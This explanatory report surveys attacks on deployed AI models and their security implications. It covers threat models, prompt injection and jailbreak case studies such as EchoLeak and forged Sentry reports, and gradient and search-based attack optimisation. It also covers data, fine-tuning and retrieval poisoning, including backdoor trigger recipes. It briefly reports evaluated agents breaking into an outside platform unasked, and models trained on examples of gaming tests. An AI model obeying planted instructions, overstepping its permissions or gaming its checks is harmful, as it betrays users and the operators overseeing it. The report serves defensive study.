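# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI models and the risk of widespread disruption

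## What counts as an attack on a deployed AI model?

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model act against the people it serves, give up information it should keep, or stop working. Such attacks are about two decades old. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Those targets were narrow, but developers now build many products on a small number of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), so a weakness in one model can affect a wide range of products and their users.

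A deployed model is a model in service, together with the software, data and permissions around it. Specialists disagree about how much of this a definition of attacks should cover. Vassilev and colleagues confine their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, include the software, hardware and supply chain. They argue that an intruder who already has access to a system will often find ordinary hacking of its AI component more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. The wider definition is better suited to studying disruption. A dependent system (a product, organisation or agent that stops working properly if the model behind it is subverted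 or unavailable) can fail just as badly when an attacker disables the servers as when an attacker manipulates the model's outputs.

### One request, step by step

An AI office assistant that reads an employee's email, searches company documents, sends messages and books meetings is an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. It reaches the mailbox and calendar through connectors, which are links that let a model read from or act on another system. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the loop that drives such agents. The employee might ask the assistant to summarize this week's supplier emails and book a call with whoever is handling a late order.

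1. Ordinary software around the model, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, sends the request to the model along with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually go in front.
2. The model processes this text. If it needs a tool, it replies with a structured request instead of an answer, in this case for a search of the mailbox.
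3. The wrapper runs the search through the connector and returns the emails to the model without notifying the employee. It can fetch company documents in the same way.
4. The model reads the emails, finds the right contact and requests the calendar tool. The wrapper creates the invitation and reports back. This exchange can go round many times.
5. Once the model needs nothing more, it writes a normal answer, and the wrapper passes that to the employee.

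Everything the model receives arrives in its context window, the single stream of text and other input that it reads before it responds. The system prompt, the employee's request and a stranger's email are all in that stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security flaws in these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

An outsider can interfere at several points. Someone with a stolen password can type the request at step 1. Anyone who can email the employee, or edit a document that the search will find, can add text that the model will read at step 3. The operator of a connected service can return false results at step 4. Someone who supplied training data or handled the model's files may have altered the model long before the request. Someone can also flood the service with traffic at any time. Rescorla counts five parties in a typical deployment: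 the model provider, the sources of training data, the customers, the suppliers of outside data and the operators of outside systems. If any one of them misbehaves, the whole system can misbehave.

### The parts of a threat model

To rank weaknesses by how much they matter, security engineers write a threat model, a description of who might attack, what access and knowledge they have, what they want and what they could damage. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to a generative model: control of its training data, control of the model itself, the ability to send it queries, and control of resources it will read, such as web pages or documents. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to "black-box", where they know little or nothing about it and work through the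 normal interface.

For the office assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who has the employee's email address. The stranger has no password and cannot query the assistant, but controls a resource, because any message sent to that address may end up in the context window. The stranger's knowledge is close to black-box, although they could rehearse to some extent by subscribing to the same product. They might want to obtain confidential mail. Rescorla describes such an attack, in which an email causes the agent summarising it to send out the user's messages.

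The damage the stranger could do depends mostly on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that only reads and summarises might mislead the employee. If it can also send mail, it might send the stranger the contents of the mailbox, and if it can approve invoices, it might pay the stranger. Other parts of the threat model can change too. For example, a dishonest employee already has a valid login and can try many wordings.

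Testing an AI model is less conclusive than testing ordinary software. Rescorla notes that many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so an assistant that ignored a malicious email in a test may still act on an identical one later. An attacker can send that email to thousands of addresses and needs only a few successes.

### What the victim loses

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that the system does what it should and nobody has tampered with its data or results. Availability means that people can use the system promptly and reliably. The stranger who obtains the mailbox breaches confidentiality. An email that leads the assistant to put the wrong bank account into an invoice summary breaches integrity. A flood of requests that freezes the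 assistant on the morning of a deadline breaches availability.

Vassilev and colleagues call the first of these "privacy", and for generative models they add a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions on what a model will produce. This is usually done with a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Misuse tends to harm third parties. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a crime may leave every product built on the model running normally, so misuse is less directly relevant to disruption than the other three categories.

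### Three routes of attack

Attackers can craft the model's input, corrupt its data or components, or deny service.

Crafted input includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, email or file. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, treats jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, but the two are worth keeping apart because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually a victim in an indirect injection.

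Corruption attacks tamper with what a model is made from or relies on. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, memory or reference documents to change its behaviour. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can also tamper with the model's files or the software that runs it.

Denial of service makes a system unavailable, very slow or too expensive to run. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers both floods of requests and inputs that force heavy, useless computation. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* covers attacks meant to run up the victim's bill.

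Some of these methods can compromise more than one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under all three, since a planted instruction can make an assistant leak data, give false answers or stop responding.

Three public lists give defenders common names for the attacks. One is NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains another, called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques and of the measures against them. OWASP (2026), a volunteer-led software security project, ranks the ten most critical risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs).

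| Route | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP 2026, with rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted input | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018); indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt injection (1) |
| Corrupted data or components | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013); backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023); model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Poison Training Data | Supply chain (4); data and model poisoning (5) |
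| Denial of service | Availability violations (NISTAML.01), including energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014) | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029); Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Unbounded consumption (6) |

The match is rough, because the three organisations sort by different things. NIST groups attacks by the property they violate. It also lists energy-latency attacks, which drive up a model's computing time and power use, only under older predictive systems such as image classifiers. (A NIST notice of June 2025 reports an error on the page where its identifiers begin, so anyone relying on the numbers should look for a revision.)

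ATLAS follows the attacker's methods, and MITRE now updates it monthly. The phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. *AI Security Threats with MITRE ATLAS*, a Tutorials Dojo training guide, shows how defenders are meant to match a weakness they find to a technique such as Poison Training Data and then build alerts that refer to that technique.

OWASP writes for people who build applications, and some of the risks it lists need no attacker. Misinformation, in seventh place, can come from a model's own errors. Excessive agency, in third, is a condition that makes other failures worse. It arises when a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced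 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. That list's entry on cascading failures, in which false signals pass through automated pipelines with growing effect, is the most relevant to widespread disruption.

OWASP's ranks are a poor guide to how often each attack happens. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security company Invicti's account of the new edition, a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter came from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Voters ranked prompt injection first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to heavy spending on defence. That may be right, but the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, where a successful injection against one company's assistant may never appear.

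Model theft matters to all three routes because a copy lets attackers prepare out of the provider's sight. Vassilev and colleagues say that extracting a model is often a step towards other attacks, and Google warns that attackers can use a clone to develop attacks on the original.

### When an attack becomes widespread disruption

An attack on one assistant may ruin one company's week. Widespread disruption means that a single attack seriously harms many dependent systems over the same period. Its size depends on the attack's reach, which is the number of dependent systems it can affect, on the harm to each, and on how long the harm lasts. Duration depends largely on containment time, the time from the start of an attack until it can do no further harm. As a first approximation:

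total harm ≈ reach × harm per system per hour × hours

Suppose an outage costs 10,000 businesses $50 an hour each for four hours, while a corrupted component costs 20 businesses $1,000 an hour each for 100 hours. Both cost $2 million in total, but only the outage is widespread. Readers therefore learn little from a total unless they also see the number of businesses affected, the hourly loss per business, and the duration.

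The formula also holds harm constant over time, which it rarely is. An office can cope with an hour without its assistant more easily than a week. Stolen mail keeps causing damage after the defenders have shut the thief out. Dependent systems may also have other systems relying on them, and Smith and Ingram warn that attackers could set off cascading failures across these systems by slowing an AI system down or flooding it with false alarms.

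### Weapons, accidents and a boundary case

AI can also cause harm on that scale without anyone attacking an AI system. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails or find vulnerabilities in a bank's software, the model does what its user wants, and the victims are the email recipients or the bank. Attacks using AI and attacks on AI overlap when an attacker hijacks a company's agent and uses it against the company's own network. This still counts as an attack on a deployed model, because the attacker had to subvert the agent first.

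Attacks differ from accidents in that an adversary causes them. Google's catalogue divides the "rogue actions" of agents into accidental ones, which come from mistakes in planning or in reading the environment, and malicious ones, which an attacker induces. Rescorla reports a similar convention that treats misbehaviour on innocent input as a matter of AI safety and misbehaviour on malicious input as a matter of AI security, and adds that the line can blur. The damage alone may not show whether an attack occurred. The result is the same whether an assistant deletes a mailbox by mistake or because it followed a stranger's planted instruction, so investigators need a record of what the model read to tell the two apart.

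Some cases would fit none of these categories well. Suppose a developer is testing agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. To learn how the evaluation is scored, and without being told to, the agents break into an outside platform where other developers share AI models.

Such a break-in would not be an attack on a deployed model, because the agents are still being tested and no outsider has planted instructions in what they read. It also doesn't look like the ordinary use of AI as a weapon, in which a person picks the target. It may be an accident from the developer's side, but the platform faces a deliberate intrusion.

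The case is still close to the subject because many organisations take models from platforms like the one attacked. An intruder who altered a popular model on such a platform could corrupt every system that later ran it. Google's catalogue cites a finding that models on one such platform, Hugging Face, ran on shared infrastructure, which allowed a malicious model to tamper with any other.

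## How can crafted text or images take control of a model?

An AI office assistant that summarises a stranger's email may follow instructions hidden in it, because nothing in the assistant's construction forces it to treat the email only as information. A conventional database program can receive a customer's name through a separate channel that never runs it as a command. Programmers used this separation to solve SQL injection, an older attack on databases, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026). A language model has no such channel. It receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), which it uses to predict the next token. Labels mark where the user's request or an email begins, but they are tokens too, and training makes the model likely to respect them but cannot guarantee it.

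The model therefore has to infer from the situation which passages to obey. If the employee asks for a summary, the model should only report the sentence "please send the contract by Friday", but if the employee says "do whatever the supplier asks", it should act on that sentence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this mixing of instructions and data as deliberate. An agent would be of little use if nothing it read could change what it did.

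Developers have tried to train models to rank the system prompt above the user's request, and both above outside text. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Rijo describes the ranking as a preference that does not strictly separate the three sources.

### Adversarial images

Crafted input can also make an image classifier give the wrong label, even though the classifier takes no instructions. Anyone who can supply a picture can attempt this attack and harm people who rely on the label.

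An attacker can change a model's output by making many tiny changes to an image that add up. Suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, and adds the results to get a score for one label. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each positively weighted pixel by 0.01 and darkens the others by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the score, but together they add 2. With the usual (logistic) conversion from scores to probabilities, that can raise the probability of a wrong label from 27% to 73%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to very small changes in roughly this additive way.

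Attackers can also write instructions inside an image when a model reads both text and pictures. Rijo describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which text in a screenshot reached an agent that never read the underlying page. Images without words can work too. Rijo reports a test of shopping agents in which researchers altered only a product's picture, and the share of runs in which an agent chose that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. The victims of such an attack are the shopper and the competing sellers.

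### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and the person harmed is usually someone outside the conversation. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but this training only makes refusal likely when a request resembles the training examples. A user can recast the request as fiction, claim special authority, or approach the goal over several messages. VentureBeat cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns.

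Researchers and developers can disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker also types to the model, but the target is an application someone else built, and the victims are its operator and other customers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the example of a user who, over several turns, gets an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. According to Rijo, the security company Preamble privately reported this kind of attack to OpenAI in May 2022. The independent researcher Simon Willison named it that September.

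In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the model will read, without accessing the application itself. The victim is a user who may have asked only for a summary. Kai Greshake and five co-authors described this attack in February 2023. The attacker can hide the text from people, for instance by using white letters on a white background, while the model still reads it.

### Forged data

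A planted passage need not contain an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a variant in which the attacker forges facts that the agent trusts. They write a model's response as LLM(I, D), where I stands for the instructions and D for the data. The data has a trusted part, D_T, such as the sender's address that the mail service supplies, and an untrusted part, D_U, such as the body of the email. The attacker can only add text, D_A, to the untrusted part. With ‖ meaning "joined to", a successful planted instruction has this effect:

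LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The model responds almost as if the attacker's text had been among its instructions. In agent data injection, it responds as if that text had been trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Attackers can imitate delimiters, the punctuation that separates one record from the next. For example, part of an email's body can be written to look like the start of another message, so the model treats it as a second email from a trusted colleague. A conventional program would reject a clumsy imitation, but a language model often accepts it. When Choi and colleagues replaced the quotation marks in a common data format with curly quotes or even dollar signs, roughly 40% of attacks on GPT-5.2 still worked.

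One of their demonstrations targeted web-browsing agents that assign a number to each button on a page. The researchers wrote a product review that imitated a "Read More" button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews clicked it and bought the product. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which uses random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily guess.

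These forgeries contain no planted commands for a filter to detect, because the agent is still doing what its user asked. In the study, one widely available filter caught about a third of the ordinary injections and none of the 108 forgeries.

### Searching for an input that works

Many attackers write their inputs by hand, but a program can also search for them. The task is an optimisation problem:

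x* = argmax over x in S of log p_θ(y | c, x)

Here x is the text or image that the attacker supplies, c is everything else in the context window, y is the output the attacker wants (perhaps a request to send an email), and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that output. S is the set of inputs the attacker can use. For an image, the limit might be that no pixel changes by more than 0.01. For an email, it might be that the text must look natural and stay under a maximum length. An attacker who doesn't know c exactly can maximise the average over many plausible contexts.

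A model writes its output one token at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an attacker wants a particular ten-token output. If each token has a probability of 50%, the whole output appears about once in a thousand tries. If the attacker finds an input that raises each probability to 90%, it appears about 35% of the time.

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would move the model toward or away from the result the attacker wants. For an image, the attacker's program shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text the program uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them on the model and keeps the best. The resulting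 text may be nonsense and still work.

An attacker without access to a model's weights has to learn from its replies. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list several ways to do this, including genetic algorithms, repeated sampling and attacker models that improve through training. Another is iterative refinement, in which a language model writes an attack, reads the target's response and revises the attack. All of these methods take many queries, which cost money and may attract attention.

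Crafted text can still be very effective. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything, and an attack counted as successful if it sent an email anyway. Attack emails written without any search succeeded 0.67% of the time. The researchers then gave an attacker model the assistant's system prompt, but not its weights, and let it make three runs of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios. The attacker model succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread, which the assistant mistook for the user's permission.

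### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. An AI agent can easily become one because it usually has its user's permissions and reads text written by strangers.

The standard example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs described in 2025. Copilot can read an employee's emails and any files the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (2025) assumes an attacker outside the company who cannot query Copilot and has no inside help. The attacker sends the employee a crafted email. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot reads that email along with the other material it needs. The email makes Copilot include in its answer a link to an image whose address contains the sensitive information in coded form. The employee's software tries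 to load the image, as it would any other, and this sends the address to the attacker.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. Rijo gives its official severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

An access check would have found little wrong at any step, because Copilot was allowed to read the files and the employee's software was allowed to load images. The attack also got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser policy against loading content from unapproved domains.

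Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do harm even without a way to send information out.

Coding agents often have broader permissions than Copilot did. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that the company Tenet Security developed using Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from software. Sentry's customers publish a credential in their web pages, and anyone can use it to submit a report. Tenet put commands in false reports and made them look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent ran the commands with the developer's full privileges.

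Tenet claims the attack had an 85% success rate across the most popular agents and says it found 2,388 exposed organisations. Tenet sells protection for agents, so the success rate needs independent confirmation. The number of exposed organisations matters more for widespread disruption, because an attacker could send the same prepared report to thousands of projects.

Asking a person to approve each action offers limited protection. Choi and colleagues found that three leading coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but used the forged data to justify it. The person approving the command was therefore likely to be misled too.

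### How often current models fail

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and the definition of success. The usual baseline is the 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The competition, held on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, offered prize money to members of the public who could make AI agents break their rules. The results showed that resistance depends more on a model's family and how its developer trained it than on its general ability. Dziemian and colleagues confirmed this in a later competition.

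The later contest covered only indirect injection and used a stricter test for success. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and two models failed at least once in all 37. However, entrants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker rarely can.

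Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures for newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 counts an attack as successful if the model follows an injected instruction. Gray Swan first tried a set of attacks that had worked in its competitions. It also used Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attempts and had trained on the same scenarios used in the test.

| Source | Model and attack | Attempts | Successes |
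|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, human attackers | 271,588 in total | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of attempts |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, stock of known attacks | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of a success |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 writing code, strongest version of Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic | The same, with injection detectors switched on | 200 per scenario | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
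| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 in a browser, strongest safeguards | 10 per scenario | None in 110 scenarios |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, planted instructions | 935 in total | 0.2% of attempts |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, forged data | 108 in total | 49.1% of attempts |

Against known attacks, the best model from another developer failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Fable 5.1 is hard to fool with these attacks, but its failure rate was hundreds of times higher against an attacker that had practised on the test itself. Anthropic considers this second test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, which is fair, although a determined group could practise against a product it subscribes to.

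All of Shade's successful attacks in the coding test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and the product passes the requests it flags to Opus 4.8. That happened to about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A product can therefore be much more vulnerable to attack than the model it is named after.

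Other developers' figures are harder to compare. In VentureBeat's comparison of three developers, only one published success rates by number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack came through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the remaining risk depends on how vulnerable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

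### What a low rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a better than even chance in 69. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, it takes about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

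Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's results show roughly how much this matters. Single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time, from which the formula predicts a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The measured figure was 4.8%. For Fable 5, the prediction is 8.6% and the measured figure was 6.5%. Attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios, so further attempts there add little. The effect was clearer with an earlier version of Shade, which succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost never all fail, yet Shade never succeeded in 9 of the 40 scenarios.

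An attacker who learns from failure can also do better than the formula predicts, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email search did. Attackers also don't run out of ideas quickly. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose AI assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect an average of 100 successes. Whether the outcomes are independent doesn't change that average, but it affects how far the result is likely to stray from it. If the assistants all share the same weakness, one email may get no successes and the next may get thousands.

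### Is the flaw permanent?

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug" because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a future design that separated the two would not be enough to prevent it.

One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, so whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval is real. If the agent sees exactly the same thing whether the department head approved the refund or an attacker made the approval up, it must pay with the same probability, q, in both cases. It then falls for the attack with probability q and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so training cannot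 lower one without raising the other.

The agent's owner can still choose how readily it refuses emailed requests. If a fraudulent refund costs $5,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $50, refusing is cheaper once more than about 1% of emailed refund requests are fraudulent. For an email that only asks to confirm a meeting, complying could easily be cheaper.

Experiments suggest that current defences miss this kind of deception. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, and one email in each pair falsely claimed authority. Two injection detectors did about as well as chance at telling them apart. A model specially trained to resist injection did worse than the model it was based on. When the user had not authorised a reply, it answered 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, while the original model answered 54.0%.

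The proof does not show that such indistinguishable situations will always exist, a weakness its authors acknowledge. Whether they do depends on what the agent can check. It could look up the approval in the company's records, verify a digital signature or ask the user. Clear limits also help. In a test where one email thread mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios. Once the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval, it never carried out the unauthorised request. The same instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

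Choi and colleagues provide the best reply to "always". They tested a defence called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and uses ordinary software, instead of the model, to block unsafe uses of it. In its strictest mode, none of their 108 forgeries succeeded, though with a sample of that size the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. But the agent completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict this trade-off, and the result shows that a developer who accepts it can get very close to safety.

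"Always" is therefore too strong for agents in general. It is probably right for an agent that must act alone on claims it cannot check, and the authors expect such situations to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

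## How can a model be corrupted through its data, memory or add-ons?

A planted email loses its effect once it leaves the context window. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to change something the model or agent will use again, such as its training data, the documents it consults, its stored memory or the add-ons it runs. The danger depends on who can make such a change, how long it lasts and how many systems rely on what was changed.

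### Training data

Developers train a foundation model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a far smaller set of examples how to follow instructions and when to refuse.

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the pretraining data, though they can't be sure that a developer will collect it. Attackers can also use public reference works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. What a model learns from poisoned text carries over to every product built on the model, and it stays in the model's weights until further training removes it or the developer retires the model.

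The same paper reports an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that attacking a large model would take a very large amount of poisoned text.

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

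Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor for a simple form of denial of service, in which the model writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. To detect the gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

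The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training on over 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger model.

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, as one earlier study assumed, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same average length, and the number would grow with the training set. A fixed requirement of 250 documents is within reach of one person. With a fixed requirement, larger training sets help the attacker, because they include more of the web and so offer more places to plant documents. But the 250 documents must end up in the training set, so if only one page in ten survived the developer's selection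 and filtering, the attacker would have to publish 2,500.

It is less clear that this would work against a commercial product. The largest model in the experiment was small by commercial standards, and Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models the fine-tuning and safety training that a product receives. They say earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive that training. In a follow-up test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in a particular situation may need many more examples.

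To disrupt many products at once, the attacker would also have to get the trigger into text that many assistants read, perhaps through a popular web page or a mass email.

### Fine-tuning data

Fewer people can write to fine-tuning data. They include the developer's staff, outside contractors and anyone who supplies a ready-made dataset. Corrupted data exposes all of the model developer's customers if the developer uses it, but affects only one product if a company uses it to adapt a model for that product.

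In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The backdoored model also did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

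Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

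The lists work at all because a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through apparently unrelated data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps by removing an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either. It mostly links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the link stays hidden in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a simple model:

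L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but its closeness to the measured 72% means little because the researchers did not estimate the constants from the data.

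Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on examples of an assistant gaming the tests of its work. Every example included a prompt telling the assistant to focus on passing the tests. Under that prompt, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4.3% before training to 6.7% after. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the training set, it rose to 15.7%. Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate hardly changed.

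A supplier could therefore sell a dataset that passes every test on its own but becomes harmful when the buyer adds good data of the same kind. Adding general instruction data instead had a weaker effect or none. The language experiments only fine-tuned two small models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in the largest models. The effect is compatible with the 250-document result, since the training sets in that experiment always contained plenty of text without the trigger.

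### Reference documents and propaganda

Many assistants search the web or a company's files before they answer. A false document can affect their answers as soon as a search returns it, without any training. Anyone can publish a page on the web, and a company's staff, or sometimes outsiders who send it documents, can add to its files. The effect lasts until someone removes the document or searches stop returning it. A public page can affect every assistant that searches the web, but only on questions close to the page's subject.

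Propaganda is the best-tested example. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI models more than human readers. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

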